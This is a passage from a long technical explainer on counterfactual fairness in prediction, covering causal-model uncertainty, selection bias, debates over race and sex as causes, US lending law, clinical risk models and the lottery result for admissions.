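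The researchers trained FairPFN on data from about 1.5 million random causal models. From each model, they generated a table in which a protected attribute influenced the features and the outcome. They then removed every arrow leaving the protected attribute and generated the outcomes again. FairPFN was trained to predict the second set of outcomes from the first table, and it learned to recognize patterns that a protected attribute typically leaves in data. A user only has to specify which column is protected.

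One of FairPFN's competitors combined all three levels, using unaffected features, latent variables and error terms. Another averaged actual and counterfactual predictions, as Zhou and colleagues do. Both received the true causal quantities on 600 artificial datasets, and averaging had lower error. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the actual and counterfactual records contain information about the causal equations that a model trained only on latent variables has to infer. FairPFN received only the ordinary data, but in 40 percent of the datasets no competitor beat it on both error and fairness.

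On the law school data, race had an average effect of less than 0.01 on FairPFN's predictions, and the model's accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. Although FairPFN wasn't given the equations, its predictions followed the LSAT and GPA error terms about as closely as those of a model trained on the error terms alone, so it had in effect learned something like Level 3.

The researchers had to fit a causal model to the law school data to create the counterfactuals for this test. The test favors the competitors that use causal information, because they rely on inferred quantities of the same kind, which FairPFN does not use. The artificial datasets are more favorable to FairPFN because they follow the assumptions of its training. When something else influences the protected attribute, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and no longer removes the attribute's effect. It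 handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single protected attribute with two values. When race was the protected attribute, its predictions also became more strongly correlated with sex than those of the unconstrained model.

Training on data from causal models doesn't by itself make a predictor fair. TabPFN also learns from such data, but it predicts the ordinary outcome. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested it in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* and found its training "helpful but insufficient" for fairness. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats counterfactual fairness, which FairPFN aims for, as distinct from fairness between groups.

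## What happens when the causal model is wrong or disputed?

Researchers usually score a predictor's fairness with an assumed causal model, often the one they used to build the predictor, so the score cannot reveal errors in that causal model.

### What experiments can and cannot test

Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments on every variable generally cannot show which structural equations are right. Suppose researchers could assign people to groups at random, and 60 percent of each group then passed an exam. The share of people whose result depends on their group could be anything from 0 to 80 percent. At the upper end, 40 percent of people would pass only in group 0, another 40 percent only in group 1, and the remaining 20 percent in either. A larger experiment would not narrow this range.

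This matters even at Level 1, which allows the exam result as an input if group membership affects nobody's result, but not if it decides the result for 80 percent of people. Modelers usually rule out the second case by assuming faithfulness, which is reasonable here but not proven.

| | What data can refute | What no data can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | That A has no influence on a feature, if changing A changes the feature's distribution | Whether A helps some people and harms others in equal measure |
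| Level 2 | The pattern of scores that the model predicts for each group | What the latent variable stands for, and what would happen to a person's luck in another group |
| Level 3 | That the error terms are independent of A | Whether a person would keep the same error term in another group |

Kusner and colleagues add that a model should remain provisional even after it passes every available test, because new measurements of a hidden variable may contradict it. Silva recalls that the statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, and thinks modelers should keep this criticism in mind. Silva would also like more methods that report a range of counterfactual answers instead of a single one. In the exam example, that range would be 0 to 80 percent.

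### Hidden common causes

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, studied one way in which a Level 3 model can go wrong. Their law school model has arrows from race to both GPA and LSAT score, and another from GPA to LSAT score. It assumes that the two error terms are uncorrelated, but something unrecorded, such as private tutoring, might raise both scores. The researchers measured the consequences like this:

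1. Fit Model A, which assumes uncorrelated error terms, and train a Level 3 predictor on its residuals.
2. Choose a correlation p and fit Model B, which has the same arrows but error terms with that correlation.
3. Use Model B to calculate the scores each student would have had as a member of another racial group.
4. Subtract Model A's fitted values from those scores, and give the predictor the resulting residuals.
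5. Average the squared difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions.

No one can determine p from the records, so the researchers repeated the procedure for many values. A school could look for the smallest correlation that makes the predictor unacceptably unfair, then ask experts whether a correlation that large is plausible.

On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then quickly again. Negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. The second dataset was a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The predictor estimated their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organization, with race as the protected attribute. Three features have three correlations between their error terms, and some combinations are impossible. One error term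 cannot have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other. The researchers therefore used an optimization algorithm to search for the worst possible combination within a limit. Unfairness followed much the same curve as on the law school data as the limit rose.

On both datasets, the Full and unaware predictors had worse unfairness scores than the Level 3 predictor at every correlation, but this doesn't show that Level 3 is safer. Kilbertus and colleagues used a different measure for those two, the distance between their predictions and the Level 3 predictor's on the real data. That distance measures how much the predictors disagree, not how much a prediction would change if a person's race were different.

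It is also surprising that the correlation had any effect. Let A be 0 or 1, and suppose that

GPA = A + ε_G and LSAT = 2A + GPA + ε_L,

on some convenient scale, where both error terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A regression that ignores the correlation gives GPA too much credit, with a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, and gives A a weight of 1.5 instead of 2. Take a student with A = 0 and both error terms equal to 1. The GPA is 1, the LSAT score is 2, and the LSAT residual is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If A were 1, the GPA would be 2 and the LSAT score 5, and the residual would be 5 − 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 again. The two mistakes cancel, and the predictor is still fair.

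The same cancellation should occur with curved relationships if the error terms are normally distributed, as Kilbertus and colleagues assume, and the fitted curves are flexible enough. Their unfairness scores must therefore come from something else. They suspect that a slightly misspecified model caused the first jump and that numerical problems caused the last. Another possible cause is the penalty they placed on large weights, which prevents an exact fit. Fair Add avoids the issue because it predicts the LSAT score from race and sex without using GPA.

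A hidden factor linked to race itself, which these experiments did not cover, would do more damage at Level 3. Suppose two racial groups average 38 and 30 on the LSAT, but differences in family wealth at birth account for 4 of the 8 points. An applicant from the second group who scored 34 would have scored 38 if their race alone had been different. Level 3 subtracts each group's average, which removes the whole 8-point gap, so the applicant's residual would fall from 34 − 30 = 4 to 38 − 38 = 0. With a weight of 0.03 per point, the change of race would lower the prediction by 0.12.

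### One predictor for several causal models

Experts may disagree about which causal model is right. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows how to train one predictor that is nearly fair under several models at once.

A useful predictor usually can't be exactly fair under several causal models at once. Suppose one expert thinks that belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 adds 8 points to an LSAT score, and another thinks it adds 6. A predictor of the form 0.03 × (LSAT − dA), where A is the person's group, is fair under the first expert's model only if d = 8 and under the second's only if d = 6. As more models are added, soon only a constant prediction is fair under all of them. But if d = 7, changing a person's group changes the prediction by only 0.03 under either expert's model.

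Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, t. In a Level 3 model, a predictor f is approximately fair if

|f(xₐ, a) − f(xₐ′, a′)| ≤ t

for every person, where xₐ is the person's actual record and xₐ′ the one they would have had in group a′. In a Level 2 model the counterfactual record is uncertain, so the condition only has to hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With t = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, there must be at least a 90 percent chance that changing a person's group would change the prediction by no more than 0.05. If t and δ are both zero, the condition is stricter than the original definition, because the two predictions themselves must be equal.

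To train a predictor, Russell and colleagues minimize

average prediction error + λ × (sum over the causal models of the average penalty).

The penalty for each person is max(0, gap − t), where the gap is how much the prediction changes when the person's group changes, and t is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a gap of 0.08 gives a penalty of 0.03 and a gap of 0.04 gives none. The researchers fit each causal model, generate counterfactual records, and train predictors with different values of λ. They then choose the smallest λ that meets the fairness condition, since a larger one would reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The predictor uses only a person's ordinary record and group, so it doesn't require inferring a latent variable for a new applicant.

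"When Worlds Collide" considers averaging over the competing causal models, weighted by how likely each one is, but rejects the idea. An averaged predictor could be badly unfair under one of the models, or even under all of them, and a regulator might want a limit on the worst case.

The law school experiment required the predictor to be approximately fair for 95 percent of students under versions of both the Level 2 and Level 3 models from the original paper. Error rose steadily as the tolerance shrank. Allowing a larger δ was another way to trade fairness for accuracy.

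They also predicted reoffending with the COMPAS dataset, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a commercial risk score. Both causal models were at Level 2, with latent variables for juvenile and adult criminality, but one included causal links that the other left out. Even with a small tolerance δ, logistic regression and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of unconstrained models as δ grew.

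How much protection this gives depends on the tolerance. If the Full predictor explains 12 percent of the variance in first-year averages, its predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a tolerance of 0.1 would be nearly a third of that spread. The 95 percent rule sets no limit on unfairness to the remaining 5 percent of students. The method also cannot correct a mistake that all the models share, and both law school models assume that nothing influences race and that the background factors have the same distribution in every group.

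Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, propose a method closer to Level 1. Several experts each draw a causal graph, a vote decides which arrows to keep, and the method removes the protected attributes and all their descendants. Voting can create a loop even if no expert's graph contains one. If three experts draw X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y, the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X each get two votes and form a loop. The method therefore considers the arrows one at a time, starting with those nearest the prediction, and skips any that would close a loop. The result is fair according to the combined graph, but that graph could still be wrong, because an expert who correctly thinks that race influences a feature could be outvoted.

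### Auditing a predictor over many graphs

With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs, too many for experts to consider one by one. The January 2026 paper *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a way to audit an existing classifier without choosing a single graph. The auditor first rules out some arrows, for example by requiring that nothing influences race. A discovery algorithm then looks for graphs that fit many random resamples of the data. For each graph, the auditor fits a set of equations, calculates everyone's counterfactual record and counts how many of the classifier's decisions change. The spread of the results shows how much the audit's conclusion depends on the choice of graph.

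The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative decisions that would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Constraint on the graphs | Decisions that change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature influences A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| A does not directly influence the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
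| A does not directly influence the second feature | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

Without constraints on the causal graph, the audit was inconclusive. Ruling out influences on A gave clear evidence of unfairness, while ruling out an arrow from A to the first feature nearly led to the conclusion that the same classifier was fair. Both intervals were fairly narrow. An auditor who wrongly excluded that arrow would be confident in a wrong conclusion, because the interval reflects only the graphs that the constraints allow.

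On the COMPAS data, the auditors assumed that none of the other features influences race, age or sex. They tested three classifiers that did not use race. Among white defendants whom the logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5 percent would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The shares were 28.8 percent for a gradient-boosted model and 42.2 percent for a random forest. The interval for the gradient-boosted model, 28.8 to 28.8 percent, is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out sampling error. With at most 1,230 people in the test, chance alone could shift that figure by at least 2.5 percentage points either way.

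Uncertainty about the graph affects all three levels, and this method can audit a predictor built at any of them. But it calculates counterfactuals with linear equations and fixed error terms, so it relies on the assumptions of Level 3. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Kilbertus and colleagues examined the problem such causes create, but they kept the graph fixed.

### Who is missing from the data

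Law school data include only people who reached law school. Fawkes and colleagues trace the resulting errors in counterfactuals to ignorability, an assumption of standard models. It means that if the members of one group had belonged to another, they would on average have looked like that group's actual members. Random assignment guarantees this in a medical trial. For law school, it would mean that if every male applicant had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and scored like the women who applied. But few women could go to college in the 1950s, so most male applicants from that time would probably have had no GPA if they had been born female.

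Levels 2 and 3 rely on ignorability because they assume that the latent variables or error terms have the same distribution in every group. Level 1 depends on it less because it does not calculate counterfactual scores. But selection can still cause errors when an algorithm tries to learn from the data which features A influences.

Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability for sex at birth in the general population and ask when it also holds in a selected sample. They give three conditions, any one of which would be enough:

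- The data cover everyone, as in a census.
- Selection is random, or at least does not depend on the features in ways that link them to sex.
- Selection does depend on them, but its effects cancel exactly.

Law school applicants do not meet either of the first two, and there is no obvious reason to expect the third.

In some cases, the data alone can rule out ignorability, as Fawkes and colleagues show with the Adult census dataset. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset, but anyone in the census who meets its criteria, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100, is certain to be included. Under ignorability, the same ratio would have to apply to each woman and her male counterpart. A woman who is certain to be included would then have a counterpart with a 1/0.475, or about 210 percent, chance of inclusion, which is impossible. So no standard model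 can give the right counterfactuals for sex on these data. In the law school data the ratio is 0.753, so the same proof would require a set of scores that gave women more than a 75.3 percent chance of inclusion. Failing to find one would not show that the model is right.

### The disabled applicant

Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who still does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done even better without the disability. But a standard model matches an average applicant with the disability to an average applicant without it.

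For example, suppose LSAT scores without the disability are normally distributed with mean 36 and standard deviation 6, the disability lowers the score of anyone who has it by 8 points, and only people who score at least 30 apply. Applicants without the disability then average 37.7, and applicants with it average 34.1. The gap among applicants is 3.6 points, less than half the true effect, because the cutoff excludes a larger share of people with the disability.

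An applicant with the disability who scores 34.1 would have scored 42.1 without it, which is higher than the scores of 82 percent of the applicants who don't have it. A Level 3 model fitted to the applicants adds only 3.6 points to this person's score and rates them as average.

Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and recommends the paper, but he finds the example puzzling. He compares two candidates with the same score, only one of whom has the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the candidate who has it would score at least as high as the other if both had it, and also if neither did. A predictor that rises with both the score with the disability and the score without it will therefore rank that candidate at least as high. For example, if both score 34, the candidate with the disability might have scored 42 without it, and the other might have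 scored 26 with it. A predictor that averages each candidate's two scores gives the first 38 and the second 30.

Silva's argument assumes that the predictor uses the right counterfactual scores, and Fawkes and colleagues doubt that a standard model can provide them. In the numerical example, the Level 3 model favors the candidate with the disability, but by 3.6 points instead of 8. Silva is right that counterfactual fairness can recognize exceptional applicants, but the usual way of fitting a model gives them too little credit, as Fawkes and colleagues argue.

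A school might try to avoid the problem by considering only people who would have applied whichever group they belonged to, but nobody can identify them. It could instead imagine changing an applicant's sex at the moment of application. The GPA and LSAT score would already be fixed, so only the entry for sex would change. Unawareness would then be enough for fairness, so the three levels would be unnecessary.

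### Can race and sex be causes?

Some philosophers and social scientists object to changing a person's race or sex in a causal model. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) examine diagrams with arrows from sex to choices such as a university department or career. Such a diagram treats sex as something that exists apart from these social patterns and produces them through separate mechanisms, so any arrow could be removed without changing sex. They argue that the patterns are part of what sex is as a social category, just as the way a queen moves in chess is part of what makes the piece a queen rather than an effect of being one.

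Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to race. They distinguish three views:

- Essentialists think that race is a biological trait, such as ancestry or skin color.
- Skeptics deny that races exist.
- Social constructivists think that history and unequal power created racial categories, which remain useful for fighting injustice.

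On the skeptical view, race does not exist, so there is nothing to change. On the constructivist view, race is so closely tied to a person's place in society that it makes little sense to change it and leave the person otherwise the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may require the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated. They want modelers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

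The criterion fixes only the background factors when race changes, although they also write that it keeps a person's other features the same. Their main objection still stands, because someone has to decide what counts as background.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated this debate in 2017, calling it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Researchers can, for example, change the names on job applications to study the effect of perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this answer as a justification for convenient modeling assumptions, and reply that people do not agree on how to perceive race either. Silva compares the objection to a zombie that keeps coming back. He argues that some aspects of race can be causes even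 if nobody can define a single intervention on all of them.

The experiments with names support Silva's point, but they don't justify the law school model. Changing the name on an application changes how an employer sees the applicant, but not the applicant's grades and test scores. Levels 2 and 3 require knowing what those scores would have been if the applicant had been another race all their life. Level 1 requires less, but the modeler still has to separate the features that race influences from those merely associated with it.

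The dispute also affects how much a fair predictor should correct for. In the earlier example, family wealth at birth accounted for 4 points of the 8-point gap between two racial groups. Fawkes and colleagues point out that on a constructivist view, such historical disadvantages may be part of race itself, and a fair predictor should perhaps correct for all 8 points. If race is a separate trait, it causes only 4 of the points, and ignorability fails. Protecting the parents' race as well doesn't solve this, because their race is likewise linked to the wealth of the families they were born into.

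### Reasoning backward from a different outcome

Bynum and colleagues propose a way to use counterfactuals without changing anyone's race. They note that features in census data, such as race, ethnicity and birthplace, often help to define one another, so it is hard to change one alone. They keep the protected attribute and all the equations fixed, suppose a different prediction, and work out which background conditions could have led to it. This is called a backtracking counterfactual because the reasoning runs from an outcome back to its causes.

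In their hiring example, an employer offers a job to everyone in the majority and to anyone in the minority whose qualification score is above zero. The scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. To compare people's opportunities, the method works roughly like this:

1. Decide which background factors a person could have changed, and which features count as opportunity. Here, both are the qualification score.
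2. Draw many new values for the changeable factors, and keep race and everything else fixed.
3. Run the equations and the employer's rule for each draw, and keep the draws that lead to an offer.
4. Compare the qualification scores in those draws between the groups.

Minority members get an offer only in draws where their score is positive, and those scores average about 0.8. Majority members always get an offer, so their scores average 0. The rule is unfair because the minority needs better qualifications for the same result. Bynum and colleagues also define the effort a person would need to change an outcome as the distance between their current features and their features in draws that produce the new outcome.

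The researchers tested individual opportunity on a sample of 5,000 law students, grouping race as majority or minority and first-year averages as high or low. They compared a Level 3 predictor with a Full predictor, an unaware predictor and one that guessed at random. First, they counted only the LSAT and GPA error terms as opportunity. A Level 3 predictor should do well on this test, because the same error terms lead to a high prediction whatever a student's race.

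When the LSAT score itself also counted as part of opportunity, none of the four predictors passed, not even the random one. This is because race stays fixed. If two groups average 38 and 30 on the LSAT, a coin toss gives high predictions to students who average 38 in one group and 30 in the other. The test then detects an inequality that existed before any prediction, and no choice of inputs can remove it. Bynum and colleagues conclude from similar results in a hiring simulation that fairness in such cases requires changing the process that created the imbalance.

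This approach avoids Level 3's assumption that a person's error term would stay the same if their race were different. But the law school test still estimates error terms in the same way as Level 3, so it can be wrong about family wealth in the same way. The school must also decide whether unequal LSAT scores count as unequal opportunity, and a Level 3 predictor can pass the test only if the school decides they don't.

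## What do the levels require and cost in real decisions?

Once an organization has settled on a causal model, the levels differ in the expertise, computing and personal data it needs to run its predictor on real people.

The expertise required ranges from sorting features at Level 1 to defending an equation for every feature at Level 3. Level 1 needs no more computing than an ordinary model, and Level 3 adds only one regression per feature and a subtraction for each new person. Level 2 needs the most computing because it requires sampling for everyone in the training data, then inference for each new person. Most of that computing goes into fitting the causal model. If the model has a single latent variable, such as K, a simple numerical sum can replace sampling for new applicants once the coefficients are fixed.

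Levels 2 and 3 also require each new person's protected attributes, and this requirement is harder to avoid. For example, the Level 3 applicant with an LSAT score of 34 and a GPA of 3.1 has a prediction of 0.20. If the office entered the wrong group, it would subtract 38 and 3.3 instead of 30 and 2.9, and the prediction would fall to −0.20. Applicants from the higher-scoring group would also have a reason to claim they belong to the other one, and some applicants will refuse to state their group.

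### When the law forbids asking

In US consumer lending, the law limits what personal data lenders can collect. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination by lenders, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex.

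There are exceptions for monitoring. A lender may ask for this information to test its own compliance if it tells applicants they need not answer. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If an applicant declines, the CFPB requires the lender to record these traits, as far as possible, based on the person's appearance or surname. Many lenders must also collect such data on small-business owners.

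The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law permits or requires it, even if they already have the data. The rule makes no exception for a lender that uses race only to subtract its influence. Levels 2 and 3 therefore appear to be prohibited in ordinary US credit scoring when race or sex is the protected attribute. Level 1 remains possible, although a lender with no records of race would have to rely on outside research to decide which features race influences.

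Age is treated differently, in that a statistically sound scoring system may use it but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or older. Even this restriction could rule out Level 3. Suppose credit histories average 30 years for applicants aged 62 or older and 12 years for younger ones. Measured against these averages, a 65-year-old with a 25-year history has a residual of −5, while a 35-year-old with a 15-year history has a residual of +3. The older applicant gets a lower score despite having a longer history, purely because of the adjustment for age.

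Until recently, lenders also had a legal reason to look beyond unawareness. Under Regulation B's "effects test", a neutral policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others without a legitimate justification. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, removed that test and tightened the conditions for special purpose credit programs, through which for-profit lenders could reserve credit for disadvantaged groups.

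The amended regulation, which took effect on July 21, 2026, still forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. It is unclear how this would apply to a Level 1 lender, which picks its criteria with race in mind. The Supreme Court has accepted effects-based claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them in credit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it uncertain whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

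For race and sex, these rules push lenders toward unawareness. A lender in the red car insurer's position would have to use the unfair formula, 1.5X, because the fair formula, 3X − 6A, includes the protected attribute, A.

### Keeping some of A's influence

An organization may also decide that counterfactual fairness removes too much. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with the Berkeley admissions.

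Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. If three quarters of the men apply to the first and three quarters of the women to the second, the university admits 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. A woman who applied to the second department had a 20 percent chance of admission, but if she had been a man, she might have applied to the first and had a 60 percent chance. A predictor that uses the department is therefore counterfactually unfair.

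Kusner and colleagues judge the gap acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. If the departments also discriminate, sex still needs protection, but only against that second influence. They therefore define a path-dependent version of the criterion. Write Z for the features that lie on no unfair path from A, and z for the person's actual values of those features. The predictor is fair if

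P(Ŷ_{a,z}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{a′,z}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and a′. Sex changes, but the department stays as it was. In practice, a predictor may then use the department just as it appears in the record, even though it is a descendant of sex. It still may not use sex directly.

A single feature can carry both kinds of influence. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college where race affects educational opportunity E. Opportunity affects academic preparation M, and both affect the admissions test score T:

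T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E·M + 7 × noise

The college might accept the influence that runs through preparation but reject the direct influence of opportunity on the score, which could reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test. An applicant from the disadvantaged group with E = 0, M = 0 and no noise scores 50. In the other group, the same applicant would have E = 1 and M = 1 and would score 59. To isolate the unfair path, the college sets E to 1 but leaves M at 0, which gives 54, so it should correct for four of the nine points.

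This requires far more causal knowledge than Level 1, because someone has to divide a single test score into its sources. It also requires a judgment that no data can supply, because the admissions records would look the same whether women freely preferred the competitive departments or schools steered them away from the others.

### Predicting hospital stays and deaths

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tried a related approach on the records of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2010 onward. At midnight on the day of admission, a model had to predict whether the patient would stay at least seven days (20.1 percent did) or die in the hospital (2.3 percent did). It used 368,117 yes-or-no features covering past diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures. The protected attribute was race or ethnicity, gender,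 or age, each in a separate experiment.

The researchers modified counterfactual fairness to require equal predictions only when the patient's outcome would have been the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. In medicine, overestimating risk can lead to needless treatment and underestimating it can lead to neglect, so a patient gains nothing from a prediction that ignores a real difference in risk. Death rates, for example, differed by age, at about 3.6 percent for patients aged 65 or over and 0.7 percent for those under 30.

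Their causal model is close to Level 2, with latent variables U that help to cause both the medical record and the outcome. A variational autoencoder inferred U and generated each patient's counterfactual records and outcomes. The predictor itself did not use U. It was a neural network trained to do three things:

- predict the real patients' outcomes;
- predict the generated patients' outcomes;
- give a patient and their counterfactuals similar predictions if their outcomes matched.

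The researchers varied the weight on the third aim. These are the results with race or ethnicity as the protected attribute, where the gap is the average squared difference in log-odds between a patient and their counterfactuals:

| Weight on fairness | Long stay: AUROC | Long stay: gap | Death: AUROC | Death: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
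| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |

For long stays, the gap shrank by more than 99 percent, and accuracy barely moved after a small initial drop. That drop appeared even with no weight on fairness, so it probably came from training partly on generated patients. Black patients lost slightly more accuracy than white patients. With a fairness weight of 1, AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.823 for Black patients and from 0.847 to 0.838 for white patients.

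The gain was also modest, since the starting gap of 0.0237 amounts to at most 2.5 percentage points for a patient with a 20 percent risk. Before the correction, the model predicted fewer long stays for Black patients when their race was changed, and more for other patients when theirs was changed to Black. The paper's table gives no gap for the ordinary model, so it does not show how much fairer the final predictor is than the one a hospital would otherwise use.

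Predicting deaths fairly was harder. AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.800, a loss of almost a quarter of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. One reason may be that the researchers treated "unknown" as a race. Of the patients in this category, 7.2 percent died, three times the overall rate. Perhaps staff had less chance to ask very sick patients about their race. If so, the missing entry is a sign of illness, and it makes little sense to ask what would have happened had a patient's race been "unknown".

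Pfohl and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept on past records. They warn that a model could pass their test and still be unfair in reality, because the same autoencoder generated the counterfactuals used to train the model and to measure its fairness.

### When fairness means a lottery

Clinicians can predict every patient's risk, but a college with limited places has to reject some applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness criteria work badly for decisions like the college's. They prove that, for almost every population, a rule that satisfies one of several such criteria is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning there is another feasible rule that every decision maker they consider would prefer.

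Their simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the disadvantaged group, and the college has places for half of all applicants. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score. Its decision makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity. Under these conditions, the only counterfactually fair rule that fills the places is to give every applicant a one-half chance of admission, regardless of score.

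The proof starts with the record that has the best chance of admission. If that applicant's race had been different, they might have had any score, so their counterfactual chance is an average over all the records in the other group. Fairness requires this average to equal the best chance. No record has a higher chance, so the two can be equal only if everyone in the other group has the best chance too. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must also have it.

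The college could easily improve on the lottery by admitting the higher-scoring half of each group. The racial mix would stay the same, but by the paper's equations roughly 77 percent of those admitted would graduate instead of 62 percent. The college could then give a few thousand more places to the disadvantaged group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

The general theorem rests on three main conditions:

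- The decision makers rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on who is worth admitting at all. They may disagree only about the value of diversity.
- No large cluster of applicants has exactly the same value to the college.
- An applicant's value in one world does not fix their value in the other.

An efficient rule then has only one adjustable number per group, its cutoff. The fairness criteria impose more conditions than there are cutoffs, so an efficient rule could meet them all only by coincidence.

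Level 3 violates the third condition when there is a single test score, because it assumes that a change of race shifts every score by the same amount. If that shift is c points, two cutoffs set c points apart are counterfactually fair and no lottery is necessary. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* acknowledges this exception but regards such constant shifts as unrealistic. A result similar to the lottery result holds at Level 1. If the college also recorded age, and race did not influence it, a fair rule could admit people by age but still not by score.

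However, the simulation is much closer to the exception than the word "lottery" suggests. Moving an applicant out of the disadvantaged group raises their score by 9 + E + M points. Without the small E·M term in the equation for T, the gain would be 8 points for everyone, and two cutoffs 8 points apart would be perfectly fair. With the term, cutoffs 9 points apart admit about half of each group, and a change of race would alter the decision for fewer than one applicant in twenty. A college willing to accept that much unfairness could keep nearly all the benefit of using scores. The theorem is a strong argument against demanding exact fairness but a much weaker one against the approximate fairness that Russell and colleagues proposed.

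The result also gives no weight to fairness itself. The decision makers in the theorem do not include anyone who objects to a rule because it treats people differently by race. Nilforoshan and colleagues would have colleges choose the policy with the best expected consequences and include any preference for diversity in the goal.

### Predictions are not decisions

Silva answers part of this criticism by distinguishing predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness constrains a prediction about one person, but an admissions decision involves many people, because each offer takes a place. He suggests predicting each applicant's first-year average fairly and then allocating offers by a separate rule, which could include a minimum intake from some backgrounds. He concedes that the 2017 abstract blurred the difference by using "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

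A separate rule setting a minimum intake would let the simulated college admit as diverse a class as it liked, but it would not make up for the lost graduates, because a prediction that is the same for everyone cannot identify the better-prepared applicants. To identify them, the college would need the stronger assumptions of Level 3 or some tolerance for unfairness. If the minimum intake depends on race, the final offers do too, so the college could call its predictions counterfactually fair but not its decisions.

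Silva takes more seriously the objection that a fair prediction may harm the person it is meant to help. Suppose a business owner has a 20 percent chance of defaulting on a loan because prejudiced customers stay away, but would have a 10 percent chance as a member of another, equally large group. Averaging the two risks gives a fair prediction of 15 percent. The bank may then approve the loan, but the customers are just as prejudiced, so the actual risk is still 20 percent. If the business fails, the owner is left with the debt. Similarly, a student admitted on a fair prediction can lose time and money in a program that is still harder for them than for others.

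The bank doesn't necessarily lose money overall. If equal numbers from both groups borrow, 15 percent of the loans default, as predicted, and the safer borrowers in effect pay for the riskier ones. But a rival that predicts 10 percent for the safer group could offer those borrowers better terms and leave the first bank with the riskier ones.

Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by their fair scores. The screening step reintroduces A's influence, because an owner might fail in one world and pass in the other. He puts more emphasis on sharing the burden of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could let struggling students transfer quickly to a more suitable program.

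Kusner and colleagues hope for a longer-term benefit. For example, more loans to women could lead to more successful businesses run by women, which might in time weaken the prejudice that made those loans risky. They propose using causal models to estimate such effects but offer no estimate.
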